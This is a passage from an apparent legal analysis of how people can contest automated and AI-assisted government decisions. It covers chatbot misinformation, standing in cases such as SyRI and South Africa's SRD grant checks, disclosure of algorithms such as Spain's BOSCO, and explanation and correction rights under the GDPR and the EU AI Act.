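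The Court also argued, on practical grounds, that if the government had to pay whenever its staff were wrong, it would restrict the information it gives out, and the people who depend on that information would suffer. This argument has some force for chatbots, since a city that had to honour every answer would probably switch its chatbot off. But a clerk's mistake usually misleads one person, whereas a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to thousands before anyone notices. That strengthens the case for making the city pay, but it also gives the city more reason to fear liability.

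In English law, the doctrine of legitimate expectation allows a court to hold an authority to what it told someone if breaking its word would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, that she could live in a particular care home for as long as she chose. It later decided to close the home to save money, and the Court of Appeal ruled against the authority.

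A user of GOV.UK Chat would find it hard to win as Coughlan did. Courts require a statement that is clear, unambiguous and "devoid of relevant qualification", and GOV.UK Chat comes with warnings that its answers are not advice and may be wrong. Coughlan had a considered promise from people who knew her situation. An English court also cannot make an authority pay what the statute forbids, so if Parliament had fixed the limit on Richmond's earnings and left officials no choice, he would probably have lost in England too.

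The two systems differ most when officials have some discretion, such as whether to accept a late claim. An English court could then require the department at least to take the chatbot's answer into account. American law often reaches a similar result through its regulations. When the Social Security Administration decides whether someone had a good reason for missing an appeal deadline, it must consider whether its own actions misled her. The disclaimers matter less here, because the question is whether she behaved reasonably, and many people would think it reasonable to believe an official website. A Canadian tribunal took that view of a private company in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that he should have checked another page of its site. The tribunal saw no reason why he should know that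 one part of the site was reliable and another was not, and ordered the airline to compensate him.

Legislators can also provide a remedy for wrong advice, as the US Congress did for Social Security in 1989. If someone failed to apply for a monthly benefit because the agency gave her wrong information about her eligibility, the agency must treat her as having applied on the day it misinformed her. This gives her the money she would have had and avoids the problem in *Richmond* because Congress has authorised the payment. But the statute refers to misinformation from an "officer or employee" of the agency, and a chatbot is neither. One can argue that the chatbot's answers are those of the agency's staff, who chose it and put it on the website, much as the judge in the humanities grants case treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own. It would be simpler to amend the statute.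 The claimant would also have to prove what the chatbot told her, and the regulations prefer written evidence, such as a letter or the agency's note of a phone call. If the agency does not store the conversation, her best evidence is a screenshot.

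## Who may bring a challenge

Even someone who has a decision to challenge needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular challenge. Every court discussed below would hear the housing applicant, because the city refused her request for money. Standing is more of a problem for the people around her. Suppose a neighbour's file contains the same kind of false arrears, but he scored 0.48 and the city paid him. He nearly lost his rent money and does not know it. Suppose also that a tenants' association suspects the model treats whole blocks of flats badly.

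### An injury, an interest or a right

American federal courts have the strictest test for people like the neighbour. A claimant must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The Supreme Court applied this test to computer files in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, compared people's first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked the credit file of anyone whose name was similar. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of such a mark. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people. TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to businesses and had kept the other 6,332 files inside the company.

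The Court held, five to four, that the 6,332 people could not get damages, although Congress had given consumers a right to sue. It compared their files to an insulting letter that someone writes and leaves in a desk drawer. It said a risk of future harm can justify an order to correct a file only if the harm is imminent and substantial. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that if Congress gives a person a right, a violation of that right should be enough for that person to sue.

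The neighbour's position is close to that of the 6,332. The city used his score, but he lost nothing as a result, so a federal court would probably not award him damages. He could ask for a correction if the city was about to score him again and the false arrears were likely to push him over 0.50. State courts do not have to follow the federal test, and many apply a looser one.

The tenants' association could sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone. It would have to identify a member who would suffer harm, because in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) the Supreme Court rejected standing based on the probability that some unidentified member would be harmed. If 300 members live in flats with old debts and each has a 5% chance of a wrongful refusal next year, the association can expect about 15 wrongful refusals, but that estimate would not give it standing.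 In 2024 the Court turned away doctors who opposed an abortion drug and made clear that an organisation cannot create an injury by spending money on a campaign.

English courts ask only whether the claimant has a "sufficient interest" in the matter, and the neighbour would have a fair chance of meeting that test. Ed Bridges, a campaigner in Cardiff, challenged police use of live face recognition even though the software had not matched him with anyone and the police deleted unmatched scans. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in 2020.

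Campaign groups often have standing too. In 1994 the World Development Movement won a case over British aid for a dam in Malaysia, partly because nobody else was likely to bring one. The High Court has since become more cautious. In 2022 it refused the Good Law Project standing over pandemic appointments, reasoning that a group cannot give itself standing by writing very broad aims into its constitution. An association whose members live in the affected flats has a much stronger claim to standing than a campaign group with very broad aims.

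In German administrative courts, a claimant must argue that the authority violated her own rights. The neighbour would struggle to do so because he received what he applied for. He would also face a second rule, which France and the Netherlands have in similar forms. People normally cannot challenge a preparatory step by itself and must wait to raise the flaw until there is a decision. This saves courts from ruling on every internal note, and it does not harm the housing applicant, who can dispute the arrears when she challenges the refusal. The rule works badly when a score leads to an investigation or a delay and no decision ever follows. The tenants' association would usually fail in Germany as well, because groups can sue over other people's rights only where a statute allows it, as some environmental statutes do. French courts are more open to associations because they require an interest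 rather than a right.

### Complaints under data protection law

The neighbour can bring a challenge much more easily under the GDPR. Article 77 lets people complain free of charge to a data protection authority about how an organisation handles their personal data, and Article 79 lets them take the organisation to court. The neighbour qualifies because the city holds false data about him, whether or not he has lost anything.

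He would need to prove some damage to get compensation, but less than in the United States. Austrian Post used an algorithm to guess which political parties people were likely to favour. It linked one man to a party he disliked and told no one else. He was offended and claimed €1,000. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. If the 6,332 Americans had lived in Europe, those who knew about the marks and could prove that they were upset might have won some compensation.

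Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit group to complain or sue for her, and each member state may also let such groups act without anyone's authorisation. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022, in a German consumer association's case against Meta, that a group acting on its own initiative does not have to name a person whose rights the company violated. The British government decided in 2021 not to let groups act without authorisation, so British groups need a client or, for judicial review, a sufficient interest.

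The weakness of this route is that a data protection authority can order the city to correct the arrears or stop using the model, but cannot grant anyone a housing allowance.

### SyRI and the secret risk reports

Organisations have brought most of the cases that concerned a whole system rather than a single result. The Spanish foundation Civio, for example, went to court to see the code of the BOSCO program. In the best-known Dutch case, individuals sued alongside organisations, but the court declined to hear the individuals' claims.

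The case concerned SyRI, short for "system risk indication", which the Dutch state used to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) explains how it worked. Public bodies such as municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax administration asked the social affairs minister to combine their records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including debts, housing, education and benefits. A foundation linked the files, replaced the names with codes and checked everyone against a risk model. It then restored the names of those who matched, and analysts at the ministry's inspectorate chose whom to report as worth investigating. The inspectorate had validated only one model, which was for checking particular neighbourhoods. Projects ran in parts of Rotterdam, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem.

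A risk report could stay on a register for two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned, who would learn of the report only if they asked to see the register or an investigation followed. The state also kept the risk indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour.

Two of the claimants were writers who objected to the system as citizens. The court held that they lacked standing because they had given no facts connecting them with a SyRI project. The court said it was not enough that the law could in principle reach almost anyone's data. It also turned away an official council of benefit clients because the council had no legal personality. But it admitted four organisations, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the campaign group Privacy First. Dutch law lets such organisations sue for the interests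 their statutes commit them to protect, so they did not have to show whose data the state had processed.

Without that rule, the secrecy of the system would have protected it from challenge. Secrecy had a similar effect in the United States in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law, and the Supreme Court dismissed their case because they could not show that the government would intercept their communications.

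Although the Hague court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, and that fraud was a serious enough problem to justify some intrusion, it found that the law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The state said that SyRI merely compared existing facts using a simple decision tree, but it had disclosed too little for the judges to check this. They also found that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even if no sanction follows, so treating a score as only a preparatory step would overlook that effect.

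The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. According to Privacy First, the state did not appeal, and several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

The case over South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant affects far more people than SyRI did. The grant, introduced in May 2020, is worth R370 a month, or about $23. The North Gauteng High Court's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) describes two automated checks. The first looked for the applicant in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. The second checked with the applicant's bank how much money had come into the account that month. If deposits exceeded R624, the social security agency refused the application,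 even if the money was a loan or belonged to someone else. If the results differed, the bank check prevailed.

People could apply only online. They could appeal, but the regulations barred them from submitting anything new. A woman whose bank account had received her sister's wages therefore had no way to explain this.

Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when these regulations took effect. The regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the digital process can be only part of the reason. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drop to that process. Better evidence against the checks comes from a South African research unit, which estimated in 2021 that the system was wrongly rejecting about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people because the unemployment data were one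 to two years old. The claimants cited this estimate.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, sued. They had little trouble with standing because section 38 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* lets "anyone acting in the public interest" go to court over a threat to a constitutional right. De Villiers (2021), in *The High Calling of Public Interest Representatives*, welcomes this as a break with the common law, which required a direct interest. The organisations still needed evidence from individuals, and 79 grant applicants supplied affidavits. The state did not answer much of this evidence, so the judge could treat that part as uncontested.

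The state argued that the bank check was the most reliable proof of income available and that a grant on this scale invited fraud. It conceded that the existing appeal was too narrow but argued that a wider one could correct any mistakes. In January 2025 the High Court held that the database checks, the bank check, the online-only rule and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional. The court called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's own databases up to date. It also found that officials kept using checks they knew to be inaccurate in order to reduce the number of people they paid.

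This ruling may not apply widely, because it relies on a constitutional right to social assistance, which many countries do not have, and on a finding that the state intended the errors. A city that made the same mistakes in good faith would be harder to beat in court.

The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment three months later, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The Treasury told the judges that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges asked whether people who cannot afford a phone should have to apply online (Damons, *South Africa*, 2026). An appeal normally suspends such an order, so applicants have gained little so far.

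The claimants told the appeal court that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that the state rejected 99% of appeals, as Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. An appeal that repeats the same checks on the same data will nearly always produce the same answer, which would help explain the rejection rate they reported.

### Knowing that there is something to challenge

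None of these rules helps people who do not know that software was involved. *AI and automation* (Leslie, 2024), written for the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, reports that lawyers often cannot find out what part automation played in a client's case. When they ask under freedom of information law, authorities refuse, often claiming that an answer would prejudice law enforcement. Clients who depend on an authority for money or a visa are also reluctant to sue it. Many who threaten to sue get their own problem fixed before the case reaches a judge, which leaves the system unchanged.

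Time limits make this worse. In England a claimant must normally apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months of the event. If the housing applicant learns about the score a year after being refused housing, she has to ask the court for an extension. The limit would be fairer if it ran from when she could first have known about the score.

Governments have begun to require disclosure, in very different forms. Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act would help her most. It requires anyone who uses certain high-risk AI systems to make decisions about people, or to help make them, to inform those people. These systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the duty should cover her, even if an official signs the letter. However, the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only apply rules written by people, such as a check for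 deposits over R624. Member states also decide how far their own public authorities can face fines. The duty will not apply to these systems until December 2027, a date fixed by the amendment that Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* (2026) tracks, which has been in force since 27 July.

British departments publish records about their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The standard is mandatory for central government departments and some of their agencies when a tool significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. It is voluntary for councils, so the applicant's city could publish nothing. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the standard became mandatory. Leslie wants Parliament to make the standard a legal duty, which groups like hers could then enforce.

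Australia's rule takes effect on 10 December 2026. *Automated Decision Making* (Gregor, Wong and colleagues, 2025) explains that an organisation's privacy policy must list the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they substantially and directly contribute to. The rule covers only decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. It applies to any computer program, so it would have covered Robodebt, which used a simple formula. The Privacy Act binds most federal agencies and larger companies but not state or local authorities, so here too the rule would not cover a city's housing office.

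An applicant who reads a privacy policy can learn that such decisions happen, but she has to guess whether one was made about her. The policy may be mainly useful to lawyers and journalists, who will read it. The French rule is stronger than any of these because it voids a decision that does not mention the algorithm.

### Three ways to design standing

A legislature could limit standing to people whom an authority has refused. They have the most to gain and can bring evidence about their own lives, and courts already know how to handle their cases. If the city scored 10,000 applicants a year and refused 1,000, only those 1,000 could sue, which would keep the cost manageable. But the neighbour would have to wait until the false arrears harmed him, and people whom a score delays or exposes to investigation might never qualify.

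If anyone with a score could bring a challenge, the neighbour could act early, but most of the other 9,000 have nothing to gain. If 5% of all applicants, or 500 people, asked for a full review at $150 each, the city would spend $75,000, mostly on confirming results that nobody wanted to change. Letting everyone see and correct the data behind the score would be cheaper. If a correction costs $10, 500 requests would cost $5,000, and they would catch the false arrears. The GDPR already gives people roughly this right, but few will use it unless the city tells them about the score.

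The third option is to let registered organisations sue on behalf of a group. An association can compare many refusals and spot a pattern that no single tenant could see, and it need not prove which of its members the model scored. It can also continue the case if the city settles with one member. The main objection is that nobody elected the organisation, and it may prefer a ruling on principle to quick payments for the people it represents. Broad claims can also draw judges into budget decisions, as the Treasury's R139 billion figure suggests. The South African judge dealt with this by ordering the government to plan increases but not setting the amount himself.

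Requiring groups to register would answer part of this objection. EU consumer law already requires groups that sue companies across borders to be non-profit and independent, and to have been publicly active for at least a year. A court or an independent regulator should run a similar register for cases against the state, since a ministry might be tempted to remove its critics. The law could also limit these groups to challenging flaws in the system, such as outdated databases or an untested cut-off, and leave disputes about one person's facts to that person.

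The best arrangement would probably let anyone who is refused bring a full challenge, anyone who is scored have their data corrected, and groups bring actions over faults in the system. If the city paid the housing applicant to end her case, the association could still ask a court to make the city correct the records for every other flat.

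## What changes when the state built the model itself

A city can correct its own records, but if it bought its model from a company, it may not know how the model works, and the contract may not let the city change it. A city that trained the model itself can't use those reasons to justify leaving errors uncorrected. Some people conclude that it owes the housing applicant more than a city that bought the same model would. Others think her rights should be the same, since a wrongful refusal costs her the same rent money whoever built the model.

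### Who answers for the tool

The applicant can sue the city whether or not it built the model, because a public authority is responsible for the mistakes of the algorithms it uses. Some of the countries that Ferrari Zumbini compared have written this into statute. Spanish law attributes an automated act to the public authority even if no employee took part in it. Austrian tax law treats a decision issued through the competent authority's IT system as approved by that authority.

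According to the Estonian contribution to Zußner's *An Irrational Recruitment System* (2026), the Tallinn Administrative Court ruled in July 2023 on software that assigned pupils to schools. The software seemed to aim at spreading pupils evenly between schools, when it should have looked for the best place for each child. The court held that the authority that orders a tool is responsible for the parameters it supplies. If the authority sets the wrong task, the result is also wrong, and the authority must correct it.

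This rule is hard to dispute, because an authority could otherwise escape its duties by hiring a contractor. But it only settles whom the applicant can sue, and doesn't give the city the information to answer her or the power to fix the model. Two American cases show why that matters.

### Houston's secret teacher scores

The Houston school district in Texas bought its teacher scores from the software company SAS. The company's program, EVAAS, compared the test progress of a teacher's pupils with that of other pupils and attributed the difference to the teacher. The district used the scores to decide, among other things, which teachers to dismiss. SAS treated the program as a trade secret and did not show it even to the district. The teachers' union sued, and its expert could not reproduce the scores with the limited access he had.

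In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), a federal judge rejected most of the union's claims but let its due process claim go to trial, because the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. He did not order SAS to disclose anything. He wrote that if an agency violates due process by basing high-stakes decisions on a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The parties settled a few months later, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The ruling is weaker authority than its fame suggests, since it came from one judge before any trial.

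The case also showed how hard it can be to correct a single score. The district had told teachers that it could not change one result without paying SAS to run the whole analysis again, which might change everyone else's. A much simpler scoring system shows why. Suppose four classes improve by 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, and each teacher's score is her class's improvement minus the average, which is 5. The scores are −3, −1, +1 and +3. If the 2 was a typing error for 6, the average rises to 6 and the correct scores are 0, −2, 0 and +2, so correcting one teacher's data lowers each of the other three scores by a point.

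A district that ran its own program could make that correction for little more than the cost of the computing time, but it would still have to explain to three teachers why their scores had fallen.

### Idaho's formula for care budgets

Idaho's health department used its own formula to set annual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities who receive care at home through Medicaid. In 2011 many of these budgets fell, although the people's needs had not changed. When their lawyers asked how the department had calculated the new amounts, it refused to explain, calling the formula a trade secret. That claim seems weak, since the department had no competitors and sold nothing. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which became a class action for about 4,000 people, and the department had to hand over the formula.

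The claimants' experts could then examine the formula. The department had derived it from past records, but had discarded about two-thirds of them as incomplete or implausible. The department's own tests had also found differences between regions that nobody could explain. In 2016 the court held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, in violation of due process. The state agreed in a settlement to develop a replacement.

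The Constitution required the same of both authorities, but the claimants in Idaho got further. The Houston judge could object only to the secrecy, because he never learned whether the scores were accurate. The Idaho judge could rule on the formula itself, and the state could replace it. But the department had known about the regional differences and kept using the formula, so an authority that can correct its own model does not always do so.

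### The BOSCO ruling

The Spanish state had better arguments for secrecy than Idaho did. Its BOSCO program determines who gets the social bonus, a discount of 35% on household electricity bills, or 50% for the poorest. An applicant gives her details to her electricity company, which enters them. BOSCO checks them against government databases and shows the company a green or red flag. The company must follow the flag, and the applicant gets no reasons if it is red.

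Civio, which monitors public institutions, had built a web app for checking eligibility. Some users reported that the state had refused them even though they qualified according to the app. Civio found that BOSCO wrongly rejected some widows, and in September 2018 it asked the ministry for the program's specification, test results and source code. Spain's Transparency Council, which handles such requests, made the ministry release everything except the code.

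The state made three main arguments for withholding the code. First, it owned the copyright. Second, attackers could study the code for undiscovered flaws, then use them to reach databases that record who is disabled or a victim of gender violence. Third, applicants didn't need the code to contest a refusal, because they only had to prove that they met the legal conditions, not that the program had made a mistake. Two courts agreed with the state.

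On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court overturned both decisions and ordered the state to give Civio the code (*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*). But it rejected Civio's argument that BOSCO was in effect a legal rule and so could not be copyrighted under Spanish law. The court said the program is only a tool for checking whether people meet the rules. Italy's Council of State had taken the opposite view of the software that assigned teachers to posts, which it treated as an administrative act.

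The copyright therefore existed, and the court had to weigh it against the public interest in seeing the code. The court reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. Those aims carry much less weight when a public administration writes a program because the law requires it, for public purposes and largely outside the market. Requiring Civio to promise not to pass the code on or use it for anything else could reduce any remaining risk.

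The court accepted that disclosure made attacks more dangerous, but pointed out that, according to the state's own expert report, this was true of any computer program. If that were enough to refuse disclosure, nobody could ever see the source code of a public program. The court also thought that outside scrutiny can make software safer, and noted that Spain had published the code of its Covid tracing app.

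In response to the argument that applicants could prove their case, the court observed that people who get no reasons find it hard to complain effectively, and that an automated program repeats its errors many times. The state's explanation of what BOSCO was supposed to do was not enough either, because only the code would show whether the program followed the law. This seriously weakens the view that there is no need to examine the software when people can challenge decisions in the ordinary way.

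The ruling gives Civio the code, but it doesn't grant the discount to any widow who was refused it. Like the Italian rulings, it concerns a program that applies fixed rules, which an expert can compare with the statute line by line. Anyone who wanted to know why the housing applicant scored 0.62 would need the training data and the trained model as well as the code. The court could set privacy aside because BOSCO's code contained no personal data. A city's old housing files are full of personal data, so the city would have a much stronger privacy objection to releasing them.

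The court stressed that Spain had no independent body to supervise such programs. That reason may also weaken if regulators begin to inspect the programs under the EU's AI Act, since an authority could then argue that outsiders no longer need to see the code themselves.

Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) reads the judgment as covering every public algorithm that affects people's rights. The court was more careful, saying that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code. Some other authorities have not accepted Civio's reading. Vink's *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (August 2026) reported that Civio was preparing new requests to test it, including for algorithms in social security and the public employment services.

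### Whether authors should owe more

The strongest argument for a heavier duty is that those who can do more to prevent mistakes should do more. A city that trained its own model has the old applications the model learned from and knows which ones were left out. It can test what happens if the model ignores arrears, retrain it and score everyone again. A city that rents a model can usually change only the cut-off. It would be odd to ask no more of the first city than of the second when the first could prevent many more mistakes. Ferrari Zumbini compares an authority's responsibility for its algorithm to a manufacturer's responsibility for its product.

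But a state that builds its own tools also judges its own work. A city that buys a bad model can complain to the supplier and demand its money back, while a city that built one has to admit its own staff made the mistake. The Idaho department's response to its test results suggests this is a real problem. The state can also argue that disclosure would threaten security, and judges find it harder to second-guess a warning about cyberattacks than a claim about lost sales. The Spanish government's security argument failed only at the third court, seven years after Civio's request.

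A heavier duty for states that build their own models could also backfire. If a city had to disclose everything about a model it built but nothing about one it bought, a city that wanted to avoid scrutiny would buy. It is probably better to apply the same duty in both cases and make the buyer obtain what it needs by contract. Dutch authorities already do some of this with standard clauses that require suppliers to provide documentation and allow human intervention. The Houston judgment gives cities a reason to insist on such terms, because a city that cannot inspect a model may not be able to use it for serious decisions.

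The law in most countries does not yet work like this. Experts in Zußner discussed a teacher whom an algorithm had assigned to a distant school and who wanted to see its source code. Estonia publishes the code of public AI systems online, so he could read it without asking. A Dutch authority would have to provide the code if he asked in time and needed it for his appeal. In China, a court would have to weigh a private developer's trade secrets against his interest, and he would probably not get the full code. Under EU data protection law, a court or regulator likewise weighs a company's trade secrets, as the Court of Justice held in 2025 in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet.

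Austria is the most instructive exception, because a court there cannot make the authority hand over the code, whoever wrote it. The teacher is still well protected, because the court would decide his case afresh, as it would Ms Tramp's, and may not simply adopt the algorithm's result, so he has much less need to understand the software. Who wrote the software matters most in systems like the American one, where the claimant has to show what went wrong.

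### Language models built with public money

BOSCO and the Idaho formula were each built for one task. Governments have also begun to pay for general-purpose language models, partly to avoid depending on American and Chinese companies. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus. They published its weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what the model writes), the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data.

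Other governments, like the Dutch with GPT-NL, have planned to use their models in particular public services. When Spain presented its ALIA models in January 2025, it announced a pilot chatbot for tax officials and a tool to help family doctors detect heart failure. Poland's digital ministry funded the PLLuM model and planned to use it in mObywatel, the app that holds Poles' official documents.

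Even when the state has paid for such a model, one public body may have built it and another may use it. If a Swiss canton used Apertus to draft letters about housing benefits, the canton would be responsible for the letters, and the applicant would have no obvious claim against the universities that built the model. The canton could examine Apertus more closely than a model it rented from a private company, but it might lack the staff and computers to retrain it.

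The text these models produce is rarely a decision that a citizen can contest. But if it contains a false statement about her, she may have a different right.

### Correcting what a model writes about a person

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected "without undue delay". It binds public authorities as well as companies, and people can use it without waiting for a decision. Swiss data protection law contains a similar right.

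Whether data is inaccurate depends on its purpose. The EU's Court of Justice explained this in the 2017 case of Peter Nowak, who had failed an accountancy exam and wanted to see his script. A candidate cannot use data protection law to correct his wrong answers, because the script is supposed to show what he knew. But the script would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed up the papers and given him someone else's answers.

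The housing applicant's case looks much like that of the mixed-up papers. The model calculated her score of 0.62 from another tenant's debts, so she can demand that the city correct the arrears. She also has a good argument that it must replace the score, though the city might say that 0.62 accurately records what the model calculated. Article 16 does not by itself require the city to reconsider the refusal, so she would still need to appeal, but with a corrected file.

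The right works equally well for text that an authority has stored. An AI summary of an asylum interview is inaccurate if it contains something the claimant never said, because its purpose is to record what she said. Once she knows about the error and complains, an official can correct the summary in a minute without changing the model.

A language model is much harder to correct than a database. A database keeps a person's date of birth in one place, where a clerk can change it. The model has billions of weights, no single one of which stores the date, and it may produce a wrong date because its training data contained an error or because it generated a plausible but incorrect one. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had replied that it could block information about him but could not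 correct it.

Regulators disagree about whether the right extends to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people have rights over its inputs and outputs but not over the model. Later that year the EU's data protection authorities jointly said that a model trained on personal data falls outside the GDPR only if the chance of extracting such data from it is insignificant, which regulators must judge case by case.

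If the right does apply, a developer can do one of three things:

- *Retrain the model on corrected data.* This is the most reliable method, but nobody will repeat a training run that took millions of hours of processor time because of one date of birth. Developers can realistically do it only for the next version.
- *Edit the weights.* Researchers can change a model so that it stops repeating a particular fact, but the fact may still be recoverable. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used such methods to delete facts and then recovered them 38% of the time.
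- *Filter the output.* Software can block or replace a false statement before the user sees it. The model is unchanged, but the person may not mind if nobody reads the falsehood any more.

The developers of Apertus chose filtering. When they released the model, they promised a filter that would reflect the deletion requests they received, and they advised users to download an updated filter every six months. This is a reasonable solution for a public service, which can install the filter and keep it up to date. But anyone may download Apertus, and its developers cannot make a company in another country use the filter. Citizens can examine the model because it is open, but some copies may never be corrected for the same reason.

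A public service is usually better off keeping personal data out of the model. An assistant can instead look up a resident's details in the city's records each time she asks, so correcting the record also corrects the next answer. The assistant may still misread a record, but the city can check the answer against that record.

### A say over the model as a whole

Correcting a false statement does not give anyone influence over what the state trained the model on or what it uses the model for. Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a little more influence. A person can object when an authority processes her data for a public task, and the authority must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. She could use this to ask the city to leave her old application out of the next training run. But if only people with good reasons to distrust the city objected, the model would learn less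 about people like them.

Beyond that, citizens have the same influence over a public model as over a public road. They can vote, lobby and ask for documents, and a council can refuse to pay. Publishing the training material makes this easier, since critics of Apertus can see what went into it without seven years of litigation. But publication gives them no power to change the model. Its training data includes Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages. A speaker who finds that it writes Romansh badly can report the mistakes but has no right to have them fixed.

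## What a person must be told in order to contest an output

To contest the city's refusal, the housing applicant needs to know which facts about her went into the model and which of them made the difference. Publishing the model's code and training data does not tell her this. European law now gives people some of this information, but it does not quite match what researchers have found could get a refusal reversed.

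### Explaining what was actually done

In the leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. But that score showed very good credit, so it could not have been the reason for the refusal.

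An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company owed CK more information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. She sued again, and the next court asked an expert what the company should give her. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

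Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and that its main purpose is to let her give her views and contest the decision. A formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

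A short, plain explanation is easy to understand but hard to check, as CK's experience shows. The Court's answer on trade secrets helps, because a company that claims secrecy must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A judge who has the formula can compare it with the explanation, so the person doesn't have to. But someone has to get the case that far, and CK was still in court more than five years after the first ruling in her favour.

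The judgment should also apply to public authorities, because Article 15, unlike the right to contest in Article 22(3), is not limited to decisions based on a contract or consent. If the city's software refused the housing applicant by itself, the city owes her this explanation unless a law validly restricts it. If an official was meaningfully involved, she needs another legal basis for an explanation.

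### When people can use Article 86

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of the cases that the GDPR misses. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if an official signs it. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

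AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may achieve little because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. The overlap matters less for the housing applicant, because the GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply when an official has reviewed her file with some care. However, the "main elements" that Article 86 entitles her to have explained may not include the data. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 does not state this requirement, but a court could derive the content of the explanation from its purpose, as the Court of Justice did for the GDPR.

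This right, set out in Article 86, has probably applied since 2 August 2026, though the date is hard to establish. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave that date in a manual that predates the European Union's July 2026 amendment of the Act. The amending regulation kept it as the general date, according to its preamble, and postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. For systems such as those that assess benefit claims, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027, a date that the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also gives. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement should not affect it.

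But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in Section 1 of Chapter III. A city could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules take effect in December 2027. The applicant could answer that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the city can already check that list. Her argument seems better, since the legislators could easily have postponed Article 86 as well and did not. She should therefore ask for an explanation now, but she cannot be sure of getting one until December 2027, when the city can no longer make that argument.

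### The French notice

France requires more of its authorities, and has done so for longer. Under Article L. 311-3-1 of its code on relations between the public and the administration, a person who learns from a decision that the authority used an algorithm can ask for the algorithm's rules and the main features of its use. A decree specifies that she can learn how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and weights applied to her case, and the operations it carried out.

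This comes close to what the housing applicant needs, because the source of the data would show her that the arrears came from a record about her address. The duty also covers decisions in which an official took part, but under the French data protection act, a missing notice voids only decisions that software takes alone. Even then, the city can reissue the refusal with the notice attached.

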